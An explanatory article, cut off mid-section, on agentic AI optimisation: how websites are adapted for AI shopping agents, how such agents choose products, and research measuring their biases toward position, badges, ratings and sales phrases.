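# Agentic AI optimisation: how AI agents choose for users and firms, and how websites, sellers and regulators respond

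## What is agentic AI optimisation?

Agentic AI optimisation (AAIO) is the practice of shaping websites, data and online services so that AI agents can find, interpret and use them. An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by reading its surroundings, using tools and acting. AAIO grew out of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of shaping web pages so that search engines rank them higher for human searchers. In AAIO, the visitor is software with a task to finish and, increasingly, a way to pay.

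The term comes from *Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)*, a paper by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, of Yale University's Digital Ethics Center, with Buttaboni and other colleagues. They posted it on 21 April 2025. *Minds and Machines*, a journal of philosophy and AI, later published a revised version, whose preprint was last updated on 29 April 2026. The search engine optimisation (SEO) trade has adopted the term in the same sense. Search Engine Journal's *From SEO And CRO To Agentic AI Optimization (AAIO)* tells site owners they now have "two audiences: humans and AI agents" (CRO is conversion rate optimisation, or turning visitors into buyers).

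### What an agent does

An agent runs in a loop, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. The software around the language model supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser, a search engine or a payment service. The model writes out the next step, the software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model then picks another step. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished, reaches a limit or needs the user's permission. One well-known version is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Floridi and colleagues summarise in their revised paper.

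Suppose someone asks an agent to buy an office chair with adjustable armrests for under $250, to arrive by Friday. The agent finds one for $229 that ships in two weeks, so it rejects that chair and opens another product page. The second chair would arrive on Thursday, but the page does not mention armrests, so the agent looks for the manufacturer's specification. Nobody wrote these steps in advance. Floridi and colleagues borrow the word "open-endedness" to describe the lack of a single prescribed way to do a task. Their own example is a scheduling app that learns how long its user's tasks take, tries to balance the daily workload and postpones less critical items when something urgent comes up. They also describe AutoGPT, an early open-source agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which could search for flights and hotels, compare prices and attempt a booking.

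Consumer products now do what AutoGPT attempted. In September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse and OpenAI launched one called Dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

The person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. The word comes from law and economics, where an estate agent or a lawyer acts for a principal who usually knows less than the agent and cannot watch everything the agent does. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has applied this problem to AI agents, and the revised AAIO paper draws on Kolt's work. In the office chair example, the principal is the person who will sit in the chair. The term is useful because it distinguishes that person from the several other parties involved in the purchase.

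### From search engines to agents

A search engine uses programs called crawlers to copy web pages, then builds an index from the copies. For each query, it ranks the pages in the index. SEO works on whatever affects the ranking: keywords, descriptive tags, links from other sites, loading speed, and layout on a phone. The engine returns a list, and a person picks from it.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO), a newer related practice, means editing content so that a language model answering in prose cites, ranks or recommends it more often. A chair maker that does SEO wants to rank first in search results for "ergonomic office chair". With GEO, it wants a chatbot to mention its chair by name. With AAIO, it wants an agent to be able to read the price, confirm that the armrests move, and order the chair. Floridi and colleagues compare AAIO only with SEO, although a shop may well pursue all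 three on the same page. Their comparison is roughly as follows.

| | SEO | AAIO |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make a site visible to people who search | Let agents use the site efficiently |
| Audience | People, by way of a search engine | Agents that interact and decide on their own |
| Techniques | Keywords, links from other sites, human-readable metadata, some structured data | Fuller structured data, APIs, natural-language and voice-search optimisation |
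| Interaction | The user asks and the site responds | The agent starts tasks, navigates and uses what it finds |
| Reading of content | Keyword relevance and the searcher's intent | Context, clear meaning, anticipation of intent |

Structured data here means facts that a web page presents in a fixed machine-readable format, such as JSON-LD, as well as in prose. An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or an action from another without using a web page.

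The argument that AAIO is more than a new name for SEO rests on three claims of unequal strength: the audience is new, it behaves differently, and it needs a different kind of information.

Agentic AI optimisation differs from SEO in its audience, mainly because a person no longer makes the final judgement. SEO always had a machine reader, since a crawler sees the page before any person does. But when a search engine ranks a poor chair first, the buyer can still look at the photograph and scroll down, whereas an agent may present only one chair. Floridi and colleagues make this point when they describe agentic AI as a hybrid of search engine and recommender system that will probably give users a single authoritative-looking result instead of a range.

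The claim about behaviour is the best of the three. A page only has to be readable to rank, but it also has to work if an agent is going to use it. For example, the filter for armrests must respond, the basket must accept the chair, and the delivery date must appear before payment. These were never the main concern of SEO, and a site can do well in search results even if every agent that tries its checkout fails to complete it.

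The claim about information is weaker. Floridi and colleagues argue that keyword density and meta tags may not suffice for agents, which need richer metadata, robust APIs and live data such as current prices. That is reasonable, but much of their list of AAIO techniques is already good SEO practice, including structured data, fast loading and a logical site architecture. The list also includes mobile-first design, though it is not clear why a phone layout would matter to an agent.

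### Building the environment around the machine

The paper builds on Floridi's older thesis that AI succeeds when people structure the environment around it. In his view, this success does not depend on intelligence, which he thinks AI lacks. Engineers call this structuring enveloping. A robot's envelope is the space in which it works reliably, and designers arrange that space to suit the robot. A dishwasher, for example, cannot clear a table or tell a saucepan from a plate, but it washes well because somebody built a closed box around a few simple motions and the household loads it.

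Floridi and colleagues ask whether the web is also a suitable environment for agents. If their thesis is right, agents will improve as sites adapt to them, and sites will adapt as agents multiply. They call this a virtuous cycle.

A reader can accept the practical part of this argument without the philosophical part. Someone who thinks current models reason very well can still expect them to make fewer mistakes when a price is in a clean data field than when it is inside an image. The more serious problem for the thesis is that a capable enough agent can cope with a messy site, much as a person does, which leaves the site's owner little reason to tidy it up.

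Evidence from late 2026 suggests that agents use both systems built for software and websites built for people. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) draws on orders placed around Black Friday and Cyber Monday with merchants that use Forter, a fraud-prevention company. In the week of 23 November, 20% of the orders that agents placed went through a commerce protocol, a standard that lets software order from a shop directly. The other 80% took some other route, presumably mostly the checkout pages that shops had built for people. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the agents called Dots can also sign in to ordinary websites with a stored password.

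The companies that run agents do not expect that to last. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts in October 2026 that the market would "evolve away from agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human". *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a consumer's agent and a business's agent should deal with each other. Li has an interest in that outcome because Meta would help to write the rules. Li also conceded that adoption "will likely be uneven" among businesses that fear losing their direct tie to customers. Floridi's thesis looks sounder as a forecast of where large firms will invest than as an explanation of how agents bought things in 2026.

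### What the paper rests on

The AAIO paper is a conceptual article. It names a practice, classifies it and warns about it, but reports no experiment showing that agents do better on optimised sites than on ordinary ones. Its sources are of different kinds, so it helps to know which ones support each claim.

Floridi and colleagues predict that sites will try to "lure" agents with content made for ranking rather than quality, building on a 2024 study by Bevendorff and colleagues of how SEO spam degrades search results. They cite 2025 work by Mitchell and colleagues for their concern about agents that write and execute their own code. The thesis about environments comes from Floridi's earlier philosophical writing. The revised version also cites technical work on agents: Mind2Web and WebArena, which test agents on website tasks, and Gorilla, a model trained to call APIs. This technical work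 bears on whether agents can operate websites and tools, but it does not measure what a shop gains by adapting its pages.

Floridi and colleagues rely on trade writing for their practical advice, including pieces from the marketing agency Razorfish, the data company Snowplow, LinkedIn and the Forbes Technology Council, a members' column for technology executives. They cite the Forbes piece to support the claim that well-documented APIs make agents more reliable and effective. That may well be true, but a column by executives is not a test of it. They also rely on a web article for their sense of scale, citing its figure of 8.4 billion voice assistants in February 2025, which is more than the number of people alive. But a voice assistant that came with a phone is not an agent, and many of the 8.4 billion may never have been used for anything more than setting a timer.

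### Two senses of the phrase

"Agentic AI optimisation" (AAIO) can mean either optimising the environment for agents, so that they can use it, or the optimising that agents do for a principal, such as finding the cheapest flight, the best-fitting chair or the supplier with the shortest delay. Floridi and colleagues use the phrase in the first sense. They write that AAIO "explicitly optimises content for autonomous artificial agents", and every technique they list is something a website's owner does to the site.

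OpenAI's advertising focuses on the other sense. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Here the agent pursues its principal's interest without any change to a website.

Understanding the first sense requires understanding the second, because whether a page suits agents depends on how agents choose. If agents gave great weight to delivery dates, shops would put those dates in their structured data, and if agents favoured confident adjectives, shops would use more of them. The developers of agents can then change how their systems weigh such things, and shops can change their pages again in response.

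An agent can also read a page correctly and still choose badly. It may extract every fact about forty chairs without an error, then buy the wrong one because it gave too much weight to a small discount or took the first acceptable result. Better markup would not prevent that mistake. The AAIO paper itself uses the second sense whenever it turns to people. The scheduling app it describes makes "trade-off decisions on your behalf", and its main ethical worry, that AI systems will write for other AI systems with little human involvement at either end, is about whose interests the final choice serves.

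### Who optimises what when an agent buys a chair

In the office chair example, the buyer has stated a budget, a feature and a deadline. The agent has to guess everything else, such as whether a five-year warranty is worth an extra $30 or whether the buyer minds assembling furniture. Because it cannot observe the buyer's comfort, it optimises its own estimate of what the buyer wants, based on the one-sentence request and whatever it already knows about the buyer.

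The agent then searches a site such as a marketplace, which lists products from many sellers. The marketplace decides which chairs appear and in what order. It typically earns its money from commissions and advertising, so it ranks chairs partly by what they earn it and partly by how well they match the query. The agent may never see a chair on the fourth page of results, however well it would have suited the user.

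Each shop controls its own listing. It can publish the price, stock, dimensions and delivery date in structured form, which is AAIO in the paper's sense. It can also rewrite the description so that a language model is more likely to recommend the chair, which is GEO. Clearer data helps both the shop and the buyer when the chair meets the buyer's request. But because the shop wants a sale at a good margin, it may also gain from a description that makes an unsuitable chair seem to meet the request.

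Payment is the last step, and it usually involves the buyer again. Ortiz describes Wallet, a ChatGPT feature that completes purchases with the user's approval. OpenAI opened it to American subscribers of its $20 plan on 2 December 2026. The approval is a real check but a narrower one than it looks, because the buyer can accept or reject the chair the agent chose but does not see the thirty-nine it passed over.

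The company that runs the agent influences every step out of the user's view. It trains or selects the model, writes the standing instructions and decides which shops and payment services to connect, and it also has to earn money. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while basic use stays free for consumers. Osmonbekov points out that this could also give Meta more influence over which sellers people discover. Meta would earn nothing from such a fee if the agent reported that no chair under $250 is worth buying, though that may sometimes be the most useful answer.

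### How many people use consumer agents

Muse has the clearest published numbers. Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents since 8 September. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase came to more than $200. Setting up an account is weak evidence of use, however. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch, gives just over 3 million people who typed at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million who used the agent in some way. The two sets of figures come from different weeks, so dividing one by the other would be misleading.

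OpenAI first restricted Dots to subscribers who paid $100 a month, partly because the agents need so much computing power. On 2 December 2026 it extended Dots to the $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Forlini reports that OpenAI credits efficiency gains for the change, since its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks. Price matters a good deal for the adoption of agents, because an agent that opens forty product pages uses far more computation than a chatbot that answers one question.

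Counts of users do not show how much agents buy, and the headline figures on agent purchases can mislead. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% in a year. These visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, up from 17% a year earlier. But Adobe counts people who took advice from an AI service, clicked on a link in it and then shopped for themselves. The higher purchase rate also does not show that the AI persuaded anyone, because a person who has already compared chairs with a chatbot is closer to a decision on arriving at the site.

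Agents complete very few orders themselves. Forter counted 197 times as many such orders in the five days to 30 November 2026 as in the peak season of 2025, but the starting number was small. In *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026), Manic puts the agents' share at about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%, on a day when more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose. Orders placed through agents tend to be larger, averaging $218 on Forter's network against $98 for direct purchases, which fits Meta's figure for Muse. A $250 office chair is close to the typical case. For most shops at the end of 2026, any return from making pages easier for machines to read still comes through people who read the AI's advice and then click.

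## How does an AI agent choose on someone's behalf?

An AI agent asked to buy or recommend an office chair has to turn a short request into a single product. It fills in what the user left out, searches for candidates, reads their listings, and weighs price against ratings and features. It then names a product or puts it in the basket. The request rarely determines all of these choices, so the rest depend on the language model's own tendencies. Some are sensible, such as preferring the chair with more reviews, but others are unrelated to the product, such as preferring whatever appears in the top row of the page.

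### Filling in what the user left out

The buyer of the office chair did not mention being tall or sitting for ten hours a day. An agent can look for such facts in what it already knows about the user, guess them, or ask.

AI agents choose correctly less often when users leave more of their requirements unstated, judging by *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents. Its simulated users have detailed profiles, such as a logistics coordinator in Chicago who goes climbing before work, takes the train and owns a cat. They state some requirements in their requests and only imply others. Seven models chose correctly in 51.8% of tasks with at most one implied requirement, in 36.1% with two, and in 27.2% with three or more. GPT-5.4 did better than average but fell just as steeply, from 59.1% to 31.2%.

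The models averaged 43.4% on tasks with eleven or more scoring criteria and 34.8% on tasks with eight or nine, so long lists of requirements do not explain the drop. The models could handle many demands as long as the user stated them explicitly.

Agents would presumably succeed at some of these tasks if they asked the user questions, but they seldom do. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.8 searches, 7.7 product detail lookups and 0.3 questions to the user per task, so it asked nothing in at least seven tasks out of ten. When it did ask, its first question came about halfway through the task, after it had done much of its searching.

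However, people delegate a task so that they can stop thinking about it, and each question brings them back to it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats when to ask as a scheduling problem and tests it on purchasing decisions. The agent must pick the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver within a time limit, but the person has not told it the limit. A search returns six documents, which may include the real requirement. The rest are decoys, such as superseded drafts and the requirements of other purchases. Meanwhile, the agent can do work that does not depend on the limit, such as calculating each supplier's total price with delivery. It can also ask the person, who in some of the tests is available only a quarter of the time. An agent that does not ask may mistake an old draft for the current requirement and confidently choose the wrong supplier.

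### Searching and reading

Agents look at more products than people do, according to *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), which compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. Both agents and people were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the drop was smaller for agents. Unlike the human shoppers, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. This fits a known problem called "lost in the middle", in which language models use material in the middle of a long text less well than material near either end.

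The order of a list can therefore affect an agent's purchase in two ways. It influences which listings the agent opens, and it can bias the choice among listings the agent has already read. Researchers call it a position effect when an option is chosen more or less often only because of where it appears. To measure only the bias among listings already read, an experiment has to show the agent every product at once.

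### A shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), which pairs a shopping agent with a mock online shop that the researchers control. The shop shows eight products in a grid of two rows and four columns. It has no further pages to open, so one screenshot contains everything the agent needs.

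The agent's instructions say that the customer has no particular requirements and tell it to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". The agent examines the screenshot, explains its reasoning and calls a function that puts one product in the basket. The researchers used eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, and filled each with eight real Amazon listings that they could then alter.

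When researchers shuffled only the products' positions, 1,000 times per category, different models bought different things. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model in 45% of its fitness watch purchases, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some staplers never sold. A user who switches assistants may therefore get a different watch even if their preferences haven't changed. This doesn't show that any model chose badly, because there is no correct fitness watch for a typical person.

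### Missing the best offer

Allouah and colleagues looked for outright mistakes by giving agents tasks with one right answer. Some tasks tested whether the agent followed an instruction, such as to stay within a budget or buy a particular brand. The newer models made almost no errors on these, although Claude Sonnet 4 failed 3.8% of the time when asked for a pink product.

Other tests included no such instruction. All eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, and choosing any of the other seven counted as a failure.

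| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When one product had a better rating, GPT-4o's failure rate was close to the 87.5% expected from random choice. Newer models usually did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product four times as often as its predecessor, even though it almost always chose the cheaper product when prices differed.

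Small price differences still caused errors when every price varied. With prices scattered by about 30 cents around the average, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product 12.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 8.3% of the time. With a much wider spread, their failure rates fell to 0.8% and 4.3%.

The researchers also read the explanations the models gave for their failures. Some described all eight products as identical, so the model had apparently missed the difference. Others noted the best offer but gave no reason for buying something else. Others gave a reason for rejecting it, such as that the lower price was a display error or that the "standard" price was preferable. A model's explanation is not a reliable record of what caused its choice, but these suggest that helping models notice differences between products would not prevent every failure.

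Most of these mistakes cost the buyer little. Missing a 1% discount on a $229 chair costs $2.29. The mistakes matter more to a seller who cuts a price by 1% to attract AI agents, since some agents may not notice.

### Putting numbers on the trade-offs

Real products differ in many ways at once, so there may be no single right choice. To study how models choose among such products, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random scenarios per category, or 4,000 for each model. In every scenario they shuffled the eight products and changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the others, and a tag such as "Only 3 Remaining" on a product that had neither. They did all of this at random, so if a product sold better in the top row, its position must have been the cause.

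The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice among several options that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974. It gives every product a score, which economists call utility:

$$U_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top}x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tag}}\beta_{\text{tag}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{tag}_{ij}\} + \beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{rev}}\ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

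- *U* is the score of product *j* in scenario *i*. Only differences between scores matter, so it has no unit.
- Each *β* is a weight that the researchers estimate from the agent's choices. A positive weight makes a purchase more likely.
- *x* records the product's position. It adds one weight for the top row and another for the first, second or third column. The bottom row and the fourth column add nothing, so they serve as the baseline.
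- The sum adds a weight for each tag that the product carries.
- Price and number of reviews enter as logarithms, which means that a 10% rise counts equally for toothpaste and for a washing machine. Ratings enter in stars.
- *θ* is a constant for each product. It captures what the researchers left alone, such as the brand and the photograph.
- *ε* is a random remainder, which allows the agent to choose differently when everything measured is the same.

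If *V* is the score without its random part, the chance that the agent picks product *j* is

$$P(j\text{ chosen in }i) = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

The estimated weights, pooled over all eight categories, are as follows.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
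| Third column | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Sponsored | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Overall Pick | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Only a few remaining | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Logarithm of reviews | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

### How much the position matters

Suppose GPT-4.1 sees eight identical chairs. The top left chair gets 1.045 for its row and 1.122 for its column, a total of 2.167. The bottom right chair gets zero. Everything else cancels out, so the odds of choosing the top left chair over the bottom right one are *e* to the power of 2.167, or about 8.7 to 1. Among all eight chairs, the top left one has a 37% chance of being chosen and the bottom right one has a 4% chance. Without position effects, each would have a 12.5% chance.

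The best position on the page depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the top left chair only 11% of the time, but the one beside it, in the second column, 27% of the time. Position affects Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices less, and it tends to choose items towards the right of the page. If its visitors use different agents, a marketplace can no longer assume it has one best spot to offer or to sell to advertisers.

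Moving to the top row raises a product's score and a higher price lowers it, so the weights can be used to calculate the price rise that would cancel the benefit of the move. This is 91% for GPT-4.1 (a factor of *e* to the power of 1.045 ÷ 1.612), 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures call for some caution because fewer than 2% of the random price changes in the experiment were that big. They therefore rely on the scoring formula holding well beyond most of the data.

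### Tags, ratings and reviews

If an agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, adding the shop's "Overall Pick" tag raises that to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Favouring tagged products may be reasonable, because on a real site the tag might reflect sales or returns that the agent cannot see. The tag carried no information in the experiment, but the agents had no way of knowing that.

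A "Sponsored" tag lowers the same 10% chance of being chosen to between 8% and 9%. Advertising can still be worthwhile if payment moves a product to the top row, because GPT-4.1 adds 1.045 for the row and subtracts only 0.248 for the tag. Low-stock warnings, which are common in marketing to people, had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose the product.

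All three models preferred lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, but to different degrees. An extra 0.1 stars offset a price rise of 67% with GPT-4.1, 35% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 28% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Doubling the number of reviews offset a price rise of 37% with GPT-4.1 and less than 20% with the others. Although GPT-4.1 gave ratings heavy weight in this experiment, it failed to choose the higher-rated product 15.1% of the time when the only difference was 0.1 stars.

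Sellers can target these weights, and Allouah and colleagues also found that rewriting a product's title could raise its sales to agents. The experiment had no human comparison group, but the price sensitivity it measured is broadly similar to published estimates for people choosing among brands. People also respond to rank and endorsements, so agents share these habits with human shoppers. But the models differ so much from one another that most of them must respond more or less strongly than people do.

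### What changes these habits

A model update can change which products an AI agent chooses. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview very slightly preferred products in the bottom row (a top-row weight of −0.071), while the official release clearly preferred the top row (0.586). After the switch, different products became the best-selling office lamp and toilet paper, and the washing machine brand Kenmore lost more than 25 percentage points of market share although its listing was the same. Gemini's top-row weight also rose without an announced replacement, from 0.344 in August to 0.659 in a repeat of the main experiment in September 2025. The other two models changed little.

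Telling the agents to ignore a product's position left most of the position effect in place. When Allouah and colleagues added the instruction "Do not be influenced by the position of the product", the top-row weight fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They describe the change for Claude as statistically insignificant, but the standard errors in their table suggest a small but real reduction.

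Telling the agent what the customer wanted had a much larger effect. The researchers kept the instruction about position and added "The user is price sensitive". The weight on price more than tripled for every model, and for GPT-4.1 it went from −1.586 to −9.243. The effect of the "Overall Pick" tag disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and shrank to about an eighth of its earlier size for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position still mattered, but less. Agents seem to rely on badges and placement partly because users haven't stated their preferences, so leaving a preference out of an ordinary request matters more than it appears to.

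The position effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of product data in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange information. The effects therefore cannot be due only to models reading the top of a screenshot more carefully, and a clean data feed would not eliminate them. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 7.5 times as likely to choose a product in first place as the same product in eighth. For GPT-4.1 the ratio was 2.9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place by a factor of two.

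The tags had a stronger effect in the plain list. "Overall Pick" raised a product's chances from 10% to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4, 56% with GPT-4.1 and 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Sponsored" cut them to 1.8% with GPT-4.1. The list had no pictures, which may have left the agents with less information. Structured data did not stop the agents from favouring a product for its place in the list, which is an awkward result for advocates of agentic AI optimisation.

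### What audits in 2026 found

The models in the ACES study were current in 2025, and several groups have since tested others. On a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report broadly the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects still differ between models, the "Sponsored" tag still lowers a product's chance of being chosen, and the shop's endorsement still raises it a great deal.

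*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses software called ABxLab, which alters the code of an existing website as the agent visits it, so the researchers do not need to build a mock shop. They ran more than 80,000 experiments on 17 models and compared the agents with people. The MIT Media Lab, where the project is based, reports that order, ratings, prices and persuasive nudges largely determined the agents' choices, and that the models followed simple, brittle rules of thumb.

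Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much particular sales phrases influence a model's choice. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. Over 113,472 trials, they switched which product carried the sentence and which came first, so that neither could distort the average.

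For GPT-4o, the main test model, describing headphones as "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% of the price, and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth 1.3%. Calling them a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, and a recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8%. The same audio experts' recommendation was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, which suggests that the experts' relevance to the product had some effect on the model's choices.

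Responding to a best-seller claim can be reasonable, because popularity is some evidence of quality. A preference is harder to justify in another of their tests, which described one product as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers and the other as returned by 1 out of 10. The facts are identical, but GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for the first. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, showed no preference.

Scarcity messages show why it helps to measure effects in money. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a price difference of 1.6% was enough to cancel that preference. Claude Sonnet chose the scarce product only 19% of the time at equal prices. These results agree with those of ACES and of Sabbah and Acar (2026), who tested eight common promotional methods on four models in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*. Only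 product ratings consistently influenced the agents as they influence people, while scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects.

The audits agree less about how much position is worth. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) notes that earlier tests consistently found language models sensitive to the order of the options, and Buecheler and colleagues found the same. GPT-4o chose the first of the two products in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence was weak. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the first product about 97% of the time, regardless of which product it was. But for the models that responded to price, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price, whereas in ACES the top row was worth roughly a doubling of the price for two of the three models.

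Much of this gap probably arises because price mattered more in one study than in the other. Buecheler and colleagues compared two products that were alike in almost everything except price, so a small price difference was decisive. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o bought it only 1% of the time. The ACES page showed eight different products, and a 10% price rise reduced the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing one of them by only about 14%. When price matters less, it takes a larger price difference to offset the same advantage. Position is therefore likely to matter most when the options are hard to compare, and least when an agent is looking for the cheapest seller of a particular chair.

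The amount of reasoning an agent does before it chooses may matter as much as the model. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because they considered them too slow for shopping. Wadi and Ma varied the reasoning effort and found that a listing's position affected the final choice mainly at the lower settings. More effort also reduced the neglect of middle listings in every model that showed it. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) also found that more reasoning helped a small model compare subscriptions with complicated fees. When Ning raised the limit on its written reasoning from 256 to 8,192 tokens, or pieces of words, the share of best choices rose from 30% to 87%.

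Wadi and Ma conclude that a listing's content may come to matter more than its position. That is plausible for an agent that thinks at length about each purchase. But reasoning uses computing power, and the company that runs the agent pays for it, so the company has little reason to spend much on choosing a $6 tube of toothpaste. The same assistant could be almost unaffected by position when it buys a washing machine and still take the first toothpaste on the list.

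## How is a website made usable by agents, and does it help?

An agent trying to buy an office chair may fail to find the delivery date, click on something that isn't a button, or reach the payment page with no way to show that anyone authorised it to pay. Different AAIO methods address different failures, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

### What an agent receives when it opens a page

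Kulikowski and More's *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for web developers, describes three ways an agent can view a page. It can take a screenshot and use a vision model to find the search box and the buttons. It can read the HTML, the code the browser uses to build the page. Or it can read the accessibility tree, a summary of the page that browsers produce for screen readers and similar tools. The tree lists each control's role (a button), name ("Add to basket") and state (greyed out).

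Agents tend to combine these views because each has limitations. Screenshots show what stands out on the page, but they are slow to analyse and use many tokens. HTML shows which button belongs to which chair, but a real page may contain thousands of elements. The accessibility tree is short, but its quality depends on the labels the developer supplied.

AI search agents, which fetch pages to answer a question, may receive less of a page's content than a browser would. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents drop some formats and do not read JavaScript, the code that many shops use to load prices and stock after the page opens. The user gets no sign that anything is missing. A shop can avoid this loss by putting the important facts in the HTML that its server sends first.

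### Structured data

Structured data helps an agent find a fact and read it correctly. Suppose a chair's listing says only this:

> The T4. Support that moves with you. Was $289, now $239! Fast delivery.

The agent has to work out which price applies, how fast "fast" is, and whether "moves with you" has anything to do with armrests. The shop could add a record in JSON-LD, using the shared vocabulary schema.org. In shortened form:

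```json
{
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "T4 office chair",
  "additionalProperty": {
    "@type": "PropertyValue",
    "name": "Adjustable armrests",
    "value": true
  },
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": 239.00,
    "priceCurrency": "USD",
    "priceValidUntil": "2026-12-31",
    "availability": "InStock",
    "shippingDetails": {
      "deliveryTime": {
        "handlingTime": { "maxValue": 1, "unitCode": "DAY" },
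        "transitTime": { "maxValue": 2, "unitCode": "DAY" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

An agent can now check the budget, the armrests and the Friday deadline without interpreting advertising copy. But the record both puts the price into a fixed format and adds facts about armrests and delivery times that were missing from the listing. If agents did better with the record than with the listing, nobody could tell which change had helped.

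Google places less importance on structured data than the AAIO paper does. In May 2026 it announced a guide for sites that want to appear in its AI search features (Google, 2026). Google tells site owners that these features do not require structured data, but recommends keeping it for ordinary search results. This doesn't settle what a shopping agent needs, because Google has its own index of the web and gets product feeds directly from merchants, while an agent that arrives at an unfamiliar shop may have only the page to work from.

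### Buttons, forms and layout

An agent can understand a page and still be unable to use it. For example, developers can style a generic HTML container to look like a button. A shopper will see a button, but an agent reading the HTML may not realise that clicking the container does anything.

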